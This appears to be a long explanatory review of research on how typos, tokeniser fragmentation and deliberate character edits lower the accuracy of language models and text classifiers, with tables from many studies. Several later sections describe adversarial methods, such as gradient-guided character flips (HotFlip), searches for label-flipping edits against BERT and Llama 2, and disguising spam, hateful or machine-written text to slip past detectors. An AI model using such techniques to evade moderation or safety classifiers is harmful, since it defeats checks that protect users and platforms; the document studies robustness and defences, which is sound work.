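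When 30% of the words had typos, telling the model to rewrite the problem made practically no difference. Accuracy was 48.7% with that instruction and 47.6% when the prompt forbade rewriting. The model already rewrote nearly all of these problems without any instruction, but about 30% of its answers contained a faulty copy. Only 4% of those answers reached the right solution, compared with 70% of answers with a correct copy. Qwen3-30B itself judged which copies were correct, so these percentages are approximate, but they fit the idea that the typos had removed information the model couldn't restore by rewriting the text.

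In its rewrite, the model turned "t", "h" and "e", each followed by an invisible character, into the single token "the" instead of spelling the word out. It must therefore have combined the letters internally before it wrote the word.

### How a model reassembles a word

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for these reassembled words inside three chat models. They call the reassembly *word recovery*. Their input was clean text split into one token per character, so the spelling was correct and only the normal tokens were missing.

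They began by measuring how many of the missing tokens they could find. After every layer, a model has a vector for each character. Yang and colleagues compared this vector with the input vector of every token on the model's list and kept the five best matches. Suppose the text is "the weather is lovely", which normally has four tokens. If "weather" is among the five best matches at any character in the text, it counts as recovered at that layer. The recovery score is

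recovery score = distinct normal tokens found / distinct normal tokens in the text

If the matches include "the", "weather" and "is" but not "lovely", the score is 3/4, or 75%. A match can come from the wrong place, for example if "weather" turns up at a letter of "lovely". Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement and counted a token only if it appeared at one of its own letters. The scores were slightly lower, but the pattern across layers and models stayed the same. Cutting words into random pieces instead of single characters gave similar results.

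A high score doesn't prove that the model uses the recovered words. They could be a by-product. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing them. Each token has an output vector, *w*, which they treat as a direction that stands for the word. At each letter of the word, they took the model's current vector, *h*, and subtracted the part that points in this direction:

new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *w*) *w*

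Take a vector with only two numbers, *h* = (3, 4), and a word direction *w* = (1, 0). The product *h* · *w* is 3, so the new vector is (0, 4). The part along the word's direction is gone, and the rest is unchanged. (This works exactly only if *w* has a length of 1.)

They made this change from a chosen layer up to the last one and varied the starting layer. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers where the words first appear, but hardly changed when they started late, apparently because the model had already used the words to interpret the text. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, but removing them greatly reduced accuracy. Most of the others became recoverable later, when removing them had little effect.

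This is stronger evidence than the score alone, but it would be stronger if the researchers also removed an arbitrary direction from the same early layers for comparison. Any change that early could do some harm, because all later layers build on the result.

In the last experiment, Yang and colleagues tested how the letters of a word combine by setting the attention weights between them to zero. The letters of "weather" could then attend to other words but not to each other. Blocking this attention from an early layer onwards lowered accuracy considerably, while blocking it from a late layer onwards lowered it much less. Blocking it only in the first five layers also lowered the recovery scores.

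They illustrate the effect with the question "What is the capital of France?", split into single characters. Normally, the model gave "Paris" a probability of more than 99.9%. When attention was blocked only among the letters of "France", Paris fell to 18%, followed by Rome at 17%, Berlin at 12% and Madrid at 7%. These answers are all capitals, so in this one example, blocking attention seems to have removed information about which country the question named, but not about what kind of answer it required.

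### Recovery scores and accuracy

The recovery score is a poor guide to which model copes best. The table shows results for ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Each model's recovery score is the highest it reached in any layer.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Points lost with one character per token | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 | 96.8% |
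| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 35.8 | 69.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest recovery score and lost the least. Zheng and colleagues measured a loss of 3.6 points for the same model on the same test, so its small loss is unlikely to be a fluke. The mismatch is even clearer in Mistral-7B, which lost 58.4 points even though Yang and colleagues found that words became recoverable in it in much the same way as in Qwen2.5-7B. Its score fell to 25.1%, about what guessing gives with four options.

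One reason may be that the highest score in any layer doesn't show how early a model recovers the words. Llama-3.2-3B reached its 69.9% in a late layer, when the recovered words no longer mattered much for the answer. Within a family of models, stronger recovery in the early layers did accompany smaller losses. Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion, and its early recovery improved with size. Gemma-2 lost 33.7 points at 2 billion parameters and 3.5 at 9 billion.

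Timing doesn't explain Qwen2.5-7B's low score, however. The model recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters, which include many of the words that carry the meaning of a question. Perhaps it needs only some of these words to answer. It may also represent the others in a form that a comparison with input vectors can't detect. Qwen2.5-7B has separate vectors for input and output tokens, and Yang and colleagues used the input vectors to find words but the output vectors to remove them. They doubt that this mismatch explains the differences, because the smaller Qwen models use the same vectors for both purposes and have weaker recovery.

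### Models that differ only in their tokeniser

Feeding a model unusual splits isolates the effect of the tokens, but it is artificial, because in practice a model gets its tokens from the tokeniser it was trained with. *TokSuite*, released in December 2025, allows a more realistic comparison. Altıntaş and colleagues gave their fourteen models the same design, about a billion parameters each, and the same sources of training text in five languages. Where two models' tokenisers shared a token, both models started with the same vector for it.

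Every model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but a token can be a single byte or a whole word, so the amount of text unavoidably differed between models. The byte-level model was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, and the one with Gemma-2's tokeniser on 471. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text and concluded that this difference didn't explain why some models were more robust to altered text than others.

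For the test, they wrote 40 easy questions, such as one about the capital of France, and had native speakers translate and alter them. They report the loss relative to each model's accuracy on the unaltered questions, so a loss of 15% would lower an accuracy of 80% to 68%.

The "noise" category covers typos, spacing errors, look-alike letters and mistakes from scanned text. Noise caused an average loss of 15% in English, with individual models losing between 10% and 19%, and an average loss of 21% in the other four languages. The model with multilingual BERT's tokeniser lost 18% in English, close to the worst result. The best result came from the model with TokenMonster, an unusual tokeniser that looks ahead before it cuts and splits the same word in fewer different ways. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains the result, but the TokenMonster model also did worse than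 others on unaltered questions.

The byte-based model gives the most informative evidence for separating the effect of changed letters from that of broken tokens, because a typo can't fragment its words any further. If fragmentation caused most of the harm, this model should have lost much less than the others. It lost 14% from English noise, almost the same as the average, but only 4% on a separate set of spelling and grammar mistakes, where the average was 11%. The tokeniser therefore seems to matter more for some errors than for others. The noise category mixes several kinds of edit, so we can't tell from its average how much of the loss comes from typos alone.

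Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the choice of tokeniser affects robustness more than model size does. In three models they trained with Llama-3.2's tokeniser, the average loss over all kinds of alteration was 26% at 300 million parameters, 26% at 1 billion and 22% at 7 billion. Size made little difference except on noise, and the average also includes alterations such as styled characters and missing accents, so this result may not conflict with the large effect of size that Zhuo and colleagues found. The fourteen tokenisers they compared differ in several ways, so the comparison can't attribute a smaller loss to a particular rule for splitting words.

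### From answers to labels

Nearly all of these results come from question answering or mathematics, and none of them is an F1 score. A maths problem is in some ways a harsher test than classification, because one misread word can make the solution wrong, while a review may contain five words of praise, any of which would be enough for the right label. The "France" example suggests that a model can fail to identify a word but still roughly identify the topic. That might be enough to sort messages by subject, but not to detect a single offensive word in an otherwise harmless message.

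In other ways, classification could be harder. A chat model can rewrite a damaged text before it answers, but a classifier like BERT outputs its label without writing anything. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, all three models kept more of their performance when they wrote a short answer than when they only picked an option. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B kept an average of 90.3% when writing and 85.6% when picking. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models benefit from the normal tokens in their own answers. This explanation is only a guess, because the two groups of tests also contain different questions.

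BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is probably the closest of their tests to two-label classification. With random splits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.0 points on it and OLMo-2-7B lost 4.0, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 19.2. Losses also vary widely between tasks for the same model. With one character per token, Qwen2.5-7B lost nothing on DROP, a reading comprehension test. On Winograd, where the model has to decide which of two things a pronoun refers to, it lost 26.6 points and did no better than guessing. A model's average loss over many tests is therefore a weak guide to how it would do on a particular classification task.

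Broken tokens alone could do serious harm to a small classifier, even though they barely affect a large chat model, if the trend among the Qwen models carried over. Qwen3-0.6B lost 34.9 points on clean maths problems, and base BERT, with about 110 million parameters, is less than a fifth of its size. But BERT is an encoder, so each letter's vector can draw on the whole word, and it has usually had extra training on the exact task. A direct test would give a trained BERT classifier correctly spelled messages with one character per token, then misspelled versions of the same messages, and compare the F1 scores.

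## Experiments that vary how much of the text is altered

Researchers have often measured how a trained classifier's score falls as they alter more of the text. These experiments change letters and tokens together, so they can't separate the two causes, but they show how much each amount of editing lowers the score. In most of them, heavier editing means both more altered words and more changes per word. Huertas-García and colleagues varied coverage (the share of words altered) and intensity (how much each altered word changes) separately, so their 2024 results are the most useful for comparing the effects of coverage and intensity.

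### Coverage and intensity compared

The three models tested are small by 2026 standards. BERT has about 110 million parameters, Pythia (a decoder) has 410 million, and mBART (an encoder-decoder) has about 610 million. Each model learned from unaltered text to find offensive tweets and to tell false posts about COVID-19 from true ones. The table shows each model's drop in macro-F1 on altered messages, as a percentage of its score on the unaltered ones. Level 1 is the mildest kind of edit and level 3 the harshest.

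| Model and task | Clean macro-F1 | 15% of words, level 1 | 15%, level 2 | 15%, level 3 | 65% of words, level 1 | 65%, level 2 | 65%, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tweets | 0.778 | 2% | 6% | 7% | 6% | 13% | 14% |
| BERT, COVID posts | 0.968 | 4% | 7% | 11% | 14% | 17% | 21% |
| Pythia, tweets | 0.719 | 7% | 8% | 8% | 15% | 16% | 16% |
| Pythia, COVID posts | 0.938 | 4% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 16% |
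| mBART, tweets | 0.744 | 6% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| mBART, COVID posts | 0.957 | 5% | 7% | 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |

On the COVID posts, the harshest edits lowered BERT's macro-F1 from 0.968 to about 0.86 at 15% coverage and to about 0.76 at 65%.

The mildest edits at 65% coverage lowered F1 more than the harshest edits at 15% in five of the six rows. The exception was BERT on tweets, where the losses were 6% and 7% respectively. On average across the table, raising coverage from 15% to 65% at the same level added 9 percentage points to the loss, while going from level 1 to level 3 at the same coverage added about 4.

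This result depends on how far apart the settings are, so it doesn't prove that coverage matters more than intensity in general. Coverage more than quadrupled, but the increase in intensity from level 1 to level 3 can't be measured on the same scale. Even level 1 often replaces several letters of a word with similar symbols. A test that swapped only one pair of letters per word might have found a much smaller loss at 65% coverage.

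The losses also grew more slowly than the number of altered words, rising by factors of between 1.9 and 4 while coverage rose by a factor of 4.3. The choice of words probably explains part of this. The editing program picked keywords by their importance to the meaning, up to 5 per message in one version and up to 20 in the other. If the first five include most of the words that decide the label, altering fifteen more adds less to the loss. The percentages 15 and 65 are typical for these limits, but coverage varies by message. In a ten-word tweet, five altered keywords would be half the text.

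Huertas-García and colleagues don't state what share of the messages they altered for these results. If the figures are averages over the five shares they tested, from 10% to 100%, they altered 52% of the messages on average. The loss with every message altered could then be almost twice as large, about 40% for BERT instead of 21%. The comparison between coverage levels still holds if every column uses the same shares.

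The researchers didn't test whether people could read the altered messages, but they describe level 1 as quite readable and level 3 as challenging to comprehend. In their level 3 example, symbols separate all the letters of one word, and "MEDIA" appears with its syllables reversed and brackets in place of some letters. Part of the loss at level 3 may therefore come from messages that people would misread too.

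Scores fell further on the COVID posts than on the tweets partly because a failed classifier scores lower on the COVID posts. Two of the models trained only on altered text failed completely, with a macro-F1 of 0.42 on the tweets and 0.34 on the COVID posts. A classifier that gives every message the same label would get about these scores if roughly 72% of the tweets and half of the COVID posts belonged to one class. The paper describes both datasets as balanced, which doesn't fit the 0.42. In its worst test, BERT lost a similar share of the distance between its score on unaltered text and the failed model's score on both tasks, about 30% on the tweets and 33% on the COVID posts.

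### Keyboard errors at rising rates

Kumar and colleagues tested more levels of alteration with a simpler edit. They replaced a random share of the characters in film reviews with characters from neighbouring keys, then measured how well BERT could tell praise from criticism. IMDB contains full-length reviews, and SST-2 contains single sentences. The second column of the table is a calculation that assumes each letter has an independent chance of error.

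| Characters replaced | Five-letter words altered | F1 on IMDB | F1 on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 22.5% | 72% | 0.41 | 0.49 |

A rate that sounds low can therefore affect much of the text. Raising the rate increases both the number of altered words and the number of errors per word. At 20%, about a quarter of five-letter words have two or more wrong letters.

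Kumar and colleagues added the errors before they divided the data into training and test sets, so BERT was trained on text as noisy as the test text. This should have made the drop in F1 smaller, so the size of the drop is surprising. However, the lowest scores don't necessarily mean that BERT did worse than guessing. On a balanced set, a classifier that finds 30% of the positive reviews and wrongly flags 20% of the negative ones has an F1 of only 0.40, but its accuracy is 55%.

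F1 fell faster on IMDB, which is also odd because a long review usually contains more clues than a single sentence. BERT's length limit may have contributed by cutting off the ends of long reviews, but the experiment didn't test this.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to the way BERT's tokeniser splits misspelled words, and they tried two alternatives. One splits text only at spaces, so any misspelling that isn't in BERT's vocabulary becomes an unknown token. The other splits words into runs of up to six characters, most of which aren't in the vocabulary either. They tested these alternatives only on a different task, rating how similar two sentences are, and measured how well the ratings correlated with the correct ones. With 10% of characters replaced, the correlation was 0.65 with the usual tokeniser, 0.41 with the first alternative and 0.46 with the second.

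Fragments therefore seem more useful to BERT than unknown tokens, but the experiment doesn't show that fragmentation caused the fall. Both alternatives already did much worse on clean text (0.69 and 0.73, against 0.89), probably because Kumar and colleagues introduced them only when they trained BERT for this task, after its first round of training with the usual tokeniser. The results at 20% noise are also unreliable, since the paper gives the usual tokeniser's correlation as 0.29 in one table and 0.39 in another.

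### Later tests with clean training text

Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, trained several encoders on 24,000 clean examples each and then added typos only to the test text. The typos came from a program that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. The program replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps letters in ways that fit a keyboard, and sets the number of typos as a percentage of the number of words. A word occasionally gets two typos, so the share of words altered is slightly lower than the typo rate. The table gives accuracy on SST-2. XLM-R is a multilingual relative of RoBERTa.

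| Typos per 100 words | BERT | Multilingual BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3% | 90.2% | 93.9% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 89.9% | 88.9% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 86.7% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| 20 | 84.2% | 85.1% | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| 40 | 73.5% | 78.4% | 86.1% | 81.1% |

BERT's losses are roughly consistent with those in the earlier study. In text made of five-letter words, replacing 5% of the characters produces about 25 typos per 100 words. Kumar and colleagues found that BERT lost 9 points of F1 at that rate, and Tang and colleagues found that it lost 8 points of accuracy at 20 typos per 100 words. The agreement is only approximate because the studies used different measures and training text.

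BERT's accuracy fell almost in proportion to the number of typos. If each sentence had one telling word, and any typo in that word made it useless and left BERT to guess, accuracy would fall by 17 points at 40 typos per 100 words. The measured loss was 19 points. But RoBERTa lost only 8 points on the same sentences, so most of the misspelled words must still have contained enough information for a classifier to use, and how much of it is lost depends on the model as well as the edit.

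RoBERTa's advantage almost disappeared on MNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. At the highest typo rate, RoBERTa lost 16 points and BERT lost 18. This may be because a single misread word can change the relation between two sentences, while a film review often contains several signs of praise.

Tang and colleagues also tested models that process text as an image and so have no tokeniser. The main one, PIXEL-base, lost only 3 points on SST-2 at the highest typo rate. It ended above BERT, at 82.6%, but still below RoBERTa because it had started at only 85.5%. This fits the idea that fragmentation contributes to BERT's loss, but Tang and colleagues caution that the models also differ in design and training. A small loss can also reflect a poor classifier. Their smallest image-based model lost less than 2 points, but it started at only 62.7% accuracy.

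In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), Abusaqer and Saquer trained RoBERTa to identify which of five kinds of group a hateful tweet attacks. They then altered 3,000 tweets in several ways, including deleting random characters and deleting whole words, which allows a comparison between damaging words and removing them. The table adds the share of words affected, again calculated for five-letter words, and the F1 lost per percentage point of that share.

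| Edit | Words affected | F1 | Points lost per 1% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.5 | – |
| 5% of characters deleted | 23% | 92.6 | 0.22 |
| 10% of characters deleted | 41% | 85.5 | 0.29 |
| 15% of characters deleted | 56% | 76.2 | 0.38 |
| 10% of words deleted | 10% | 94.2 | 0.33 |
| 20% of words deleted | 20% | 91.3 | 0.31 |
| 30% of words deleted | 30% | 87.1 | 0.35 |

Each missing word lowered F1 by about the same amount, however many words were missing. A damaged word lowered F1 less than a missing one at the lowest rate, but its effect grew by about three quarters between the lowest and highest rates. RoBERTa may be able to use most damaged words when the rest of the tweet is intact, but not when many others are damaged too. The higher rates also put more errors into the same word, which could produce the same pattern.

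Replacing or inserting characters did somewhat less harm than deleting them. At a rate of 15%, F1 was 79.0 with replacements and 81.2 with insertions. RoBERTa's score on the unaltered tweets was higher than the 95.0 it reached in cross-validation, where no test tweet is in the training data, so some of the 3,000 tweets may have been in its training set. This makes the exact figures less certain.

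Typos also affected some tasks more than others in the larger language models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Classification held up better than reasoning that had to produce an exact answer. The researchers gave 18 models worked examples and then questions with 10, 40 or 70 typos per 100 words. On a multilingual version of MNLI, even the OLMo models, which were trained mostly on English, lost fewer than 10 points at the highest rate. On maths problems, the Qwen models' accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27%.

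*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger models also tolerate more typos, though they still lose accuracy, when 1 to 16 tokens of a question contain typos. The researchers tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly without typos. Every model therefore started at 100%, so the smaller models' faster decline doesn't come from a lower starting score.

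### Small losses and flat curves

In some tests, the changes had almost no effect. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to detect spam in text messages. It reached an F1 of 94.96% on clean text. They then made mild changes to a few spam messages, such as replacing an "o" with a zero in two words, adding spaces and appending a polite phrase. DistilBERT still flagged every message it had flagged before the changes, and it also caught one it had originally missed after that message's letters were changed.

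This fits the idea that a few edits leave enough evidence for the right label. One of the messages announces a winner, addresses a valued customer and offers a claim code, so writing "customer" with a zero removes very little of that evidence. But Hummel and colleagues tested too few messages to estimate F1 under edits. In their full test set of 558 messages, the classifier had 66 hits, 5 misses and 2 false alarms, so one more miss would lower F1 by less than one point.

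Altering much of a text can also do little harm if the new form is familiar to the model. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) describes a test on 500 Chinese chat messages in which the researchers wrote half of the content words in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. The F1 of their classifier for harmful messages fell by only 0.0014. Pinyin changes every character of a word, but it is a regular, widely used system, so the model's training data may well have included it, which is less likely for a random misspelling.

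The stated replacement rate can also be misleading. Abusaqer and Saquer set their program to replace 10%, 20% or 30% of words with slang, and RoBERTa's F1 was 97.52 at all three rates, practically the same as on clean text. The identical scores suggest that the program found few words it could replace, so the tweets may hardly have changed.

In other cases, the edits do have a large effect, but it stops growing as more of the text is altered. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found that a RoBERTa detector of machine-written text missed 13% of texts when look-alike letters replaced 5% of the characters. The share it missed levelled off at about 41% once 15–20% of the characters were replaced.

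Much older classifiers could also be fairly robust. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes a 2007 experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues sorted news articles and newsgroup posts by topic. Errors in up to 40% of the words did less harm than the researchers had expected. Their classifiers counted words and ignored word order, so a misspelled word usually dropped out of the count without affecting how the classifier represented the words around it. Many different words can also make a topic relatively easy to recognise. The survey reports much larger losses for RoBERTa in a later study by Moradi and Samwald (2021), including a 33% loss of accuracy in text classification. The two experiments used different texts and errors, so they don't show that the older design is more robust.

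A classifier can keep the same label after an edit but rely on different words to reach it. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed one word at a time to find which word contributed most to a label, both before and after they edited the text. The edits included typos, missing words and paraphrases. Among the texts for which BERT kept its label, the most influential word changed in 47% of cases. In some of these cases, another word may have taken over from a damaged one. The label would then stay correct, but fewer words would be left to support it if the text were edited again.

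### Why coverage matters

Suppose a message has three words that are each enough for the classifier to label it correctly, each word is edited independently, and an edited word is useless to the classifier. The chance of losing all three is 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.3%, when 15% of words are edited, and 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 27%, when 65% are edited.

Coverage rises by a factor of 4.3, while the chance of losing every telling word rises by a factor of about 80. With only one telling word, that chance would also rise by a factor of 4.3. This example is not an estimate for a real dataset, but it shows why a classifier can still label a message with several telling words correctly after light editing and mislabel it after heavy editing. Some messages in a collection have one telling word and others have many, so the overall F1 curve will usually be less steep than the curve for three words.

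The measured losses are less steep, growing by a factor of 4 at most in Huertas-García and colleagues' experiment. The edits there were not independent because the program picked important words first, so it may already have altered all three telling words at 15% coverage. If the label depends on one word, altering that word can be enough. Edits are also not independent when people disguise their own messages, since someone who alters one insult will probably alter the others. Typos are more common in longer words, so if the telling words are long, random errors will hit them more often than the overall coverage suggests.

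The illustration also assumes that an altered word is always useless. RoBERTa's small losses on SST-2 suggest that this is often false, at least when other words can help. Heavy editing leaves fewer intact words to help. At 15% coverage, an altered word in the middle of a text has an intact word on each side 72% of the time, compared with only 12% at 65% coverage. If, for illustration, the classifier failed to use 30% of altered words at the lower coverage and 80% at the higher, the chance of losing all three telling words would rise from about 0.01% to 14%. Both figures are lower than before, but the second is now about 1,500 times the first.

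In a long text, fragmentation can also push unaltered words past BERT's limit of 512 tokens. A 300-word text averaging 1.3 tokens per word has 390 tokens, but about 917 if 65% of the words become four tokens each. The classifier then receives only the first 56% of the text. If the three telling words can be anywhere in the text, the chance of losing all of them rises from 27% to about 52%.

Four tokens per altered word is high for ordinary typos. Tang and colleagues found that BERT's input became about 30% longer at 40 typos per 100 words. At that rate of growth, 65 typos per 100 words would turn 390 tokens into about 579, and the classifier would lose roughly the last eighth of the text. Some classifiers have lower limits, such as the 128 tokens Abusaqer and Saquer used. Even below the limit, length may matter, since Zhuo and colleagues found that inserted characters did more harm to a chat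 model in longer texts. But a 30-word tweet edited as heavily as in this illustration has only about 92 tokens, so the length limit can't explain the losses on most short messages.

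## Experiments that vary where the edit falls

"The w3ather was lovely" and "The weather was l0vely" each have one altered word, but only the second edit damages the word that marks the message as praise. The amount of editing alone therefore can't predict the harm. Several researchers have compared edits in different places or looked for the place where an edit does the most damage.

### One typo in three places

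In 2020, Sun and colleagues tested how the position of typos affects a BERT classifier that labelled single sentences from film reviews as praise or criticism. The classifier was right on 92.9% of 872 unaltered sentences. The researchers then added up to ten keyboard typos per sentence, in the most informative word, the least informative word or a random word.

They ranked the words by *gradient*. A classifier's *loss* rises as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would change if a token's vector shifted slightly. If a tiny shift in the vector for "charming" changes the loss ten times as much as the same shift in the vector for "it", "charming" counts as more informative. The ranking is an estimate, because a typo usually replaces the vector instead of shifting it slightly.

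| Typos allowed | Most informative word | Random word | Least informative word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 7 | 53.0% | 51.6% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

A single typo in the most informative word lowered accuracy by 24 points, while ten typos in the least informative words lowered it by only 9. (Another table in the paper gives 70.3% instead of 69.0% for the single targeted typo.)

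These figures are accuracies, but we can illustrate their possible effect on F1 with the invented collection of 1,000 messages. If one typo in each offensive message reduced hits by the same proportion as it reduced correct labels here, a random typo would lower the hits from 180 to about 167 and F1 from 0.90 to 0.86. A targeted typo would lower the hits to about 134 and F1 to 0.76.

Which word is most informative depends partly on the classifier. Sun and colleagues also tested two older kinds of neural network on the typos they had chosen for BERT. These networks had scored about 85% on clean sentences. After one typo, they still scored 79% and 80%, and both now outscored BERT. Typos chosen for the older networks might have lowered their scores more.

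In question answering, it mattered less which word had the typo, and a typo in any word did severe damage. BERT gave exactly the right answer to 80.4% of clean questions. One typo in the question lowered this to 23.6% if it was in the most informative word, and to 41.8% if it was in the least informative one. Questions are short, so most of their words matter, and even a slightly different answer counts as wrong.

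### Why random typos ended up doing more harm

From the seventh typo onwards, typos in random words did more damage than typos in the most informative ones. Sun and colleagues explain that the targeted typos kept falling on words that already had typos. Their program ranks the words again after each typo but does not exclude words it has already altered. Raising the limit from seven typos to ten did not change the result for any of the 872 sentences. Random typos keep reaching new words, and ten random picks in a twenty-word sentence fall on about eight different words on average.

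This doesn't explain how accuracy could fall to 39.3%, because a classifier that couldn't use the text at all would still be right about half the time on two roughly equal classes. Accuracy probably fell below half because the program tries several typos of the chosen word and counts the sentence as a failure if any of them changes the label. If the classifier had an even chance of labeling each version of a badly garbled sentence correctly, and the program tried five independent versions, it would get all five right only 3% of the time.

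So "random" probably describes only the choice of word, and the program then searches for a damaging way to misspell it. This reading isn't certain, because the line of the paper's pseudocode that scores each version appears to contain a misprint, but a comparison with another study supports it. Four typos in a twenty-word sentence make 20 per 100 words. Sun and colleagues report 67.1% for four random typos. Tang and colleagues, who didn't select typos for their effect, measured 84.2% for BERT at that rate on similar sentences. The random column therefore overstates the harm that ordinary typos would do.

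Sun and colleagues also tested whether people notice the typos, though not whether they still understand the sentences. Ten people looked at 100 sentences for three seconds each. With one typo allowed per sentence, they noticed something wrong in 16 sentences when the typo was in the most informative word and in 20 when it was in a random word. With five allowed, the figures were 19 and 46. The count for informative words may have stayed low because several typos fell in the same word, or because the program stopped after one or two typos once the label had changed. People also noticed more typos in uninformative words than in informative ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that readers know words like "it" so well that "ut" looks strange.

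### Searching for the most damaging edit

A more thorough search looks for the character change that raises the loss most. Trying every change would be slow, because a 100-character text with a 27-character alphabet has 2,600 possible single replacements, and each would need its own run of the classifier.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoided most of these runs with gradients. Their classifier took in single characters and sorted news stories into four topics. One run forwards through the network and one backwards give a gradient for every character that could stand at every position. The estimated effect of a replacement is then a subtraction:

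estimated rise in loss = gradient for the new character − gradient for the old character

If the gradient at some position is 0.2 for the current letter, 0.3 for "t" and 0.9 for "p", "p" is the most promising replacement, with an estimated rise of 0.7. The program makes the change, recalculates the gradients and repeats. It also keeps the ten best versions at each step, because the most damaging single edit isn't always part of the most damaging pair.

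In one of their examples, changing the last letter of "mood" moved a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology. The classifier had given the correct topic a probability of only 57%, so a small change in the scores was enough. On average, the search changed 4.18% of the characters in a story to get a wrong label. It succeeded on more than 90% of stories even when success required the classifier to give the wrong topic a probability of at least 90%. When Kumar and colleagues replaced 5% of characters at random, BERT's F1 was still about 0.8. The two experiments used different models and texts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of it comes from choosing the edits instead of making them at random.

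The altered stories remained readable. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 600 stories, half of them altered, with at least three workers per story. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean stories and 85.71% on the altered ones. The researchers had used only stories that the classifier labelled correctly before any edits, and only altered versions that it labelled wrongly, so the result shows only that edits that fool a classifier can leave the topic clear to people.

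Fragmentation can't have caused these errors, because the classifier read single characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked at how the network represented some altered words. When they changed "local" to "loral", the words with the nearest representations were "moral" and "coral", and "local" wasn't among the closest.

In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a stronger search against BERT and RoBERTa. Their program estimates which positions in a text matter most, tries many characters at those positions, keeps the version with the highest loss and starts again. On film-review sentences, a single edit changed BERT's label in 64% of cases. If that share refers to the sentences BERT had labelled correctly, as is usual, its accuracy fell from 92.4% to about 33%. Sun and colleagues' targeted typo had left BERT's accuracy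 at 69.0% on the same kind of sentence. Part of the difference arises because the later search wasn't restricted to plausible keyboard errors.

When allowed up to ten edits, the search changed BERT's label on every sentence, using an average of 1.47 edits. The larger chat model Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, wasn't much safer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a faster, less thorough version of the search on it and changed its label on 95% of the film-review sentences. This took an average of 2.55 edits, compared with 1.74 for BERT under the same fast search.

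### Average loss and worst loss

Random edits estimate the average loss from a given kind of noise, such as the typos of people who aren't trying to hide anything. A search looks for the worst loss that any allowed edit could cause. It can miss a damaging edit, so the worst loss is at least as large as the one it finds. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defines *robust accuracy* as the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed edit. Accuracy after a search is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

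The worst set of typos can lower accuracy far more than an average set. Jones and colleagues allowed one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million versions. Their search for harmful typos tried only a tiny fraction of the versions of each text, but it lowered BERT's average accuracy over six tasks from 86.2% to 6.6%, and its accuracy on film-review sentences from 93.8% to 8.7%. With 40 random typos per 100 words, Tang and colleagues still measured 73.5% accuracy for BERT on such sentences. The search could alter more of the words, but even a random typo in every word would be unlikely to bring accuracy far below 50%.

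When people disguise their own messages, F1 will probably fall more than it does with random typos and less than it does with a full search, because they know which of their words are insulting but usually can't calculate gradients. Neither figure measures this case directly.

### Guarantees for every edit within a distance

Failing to find an edit that changes a label doesn't prove that none exists, so some researchers try to prove that no edit up to a certain size will change it. They usually measure size by *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. "Weathr" is at distance 1 from "weather". "Waether" is at distance 2, because swapping neighbouring letters counts as two changes.

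A guarantee for distance 2 covers every text that two such changes can produce. With a 27-character alphabet, a text of 100 characters has up to 5,628 versions within one edit and about 32 million within two, so testing them all quickly becomes impractical as the distance grows.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate a limit instead of testing the versions. Suppose the score for the correct label is 2.6 higher than the next best score, and it is possible to prove that one edit never changes this gap by more than 1. Two edits can then reduce the gap to 0.6 at worst, so the label must stay the same. In general,

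guaranteed edits = gap between the scores / largest possible change per edit, rounded down

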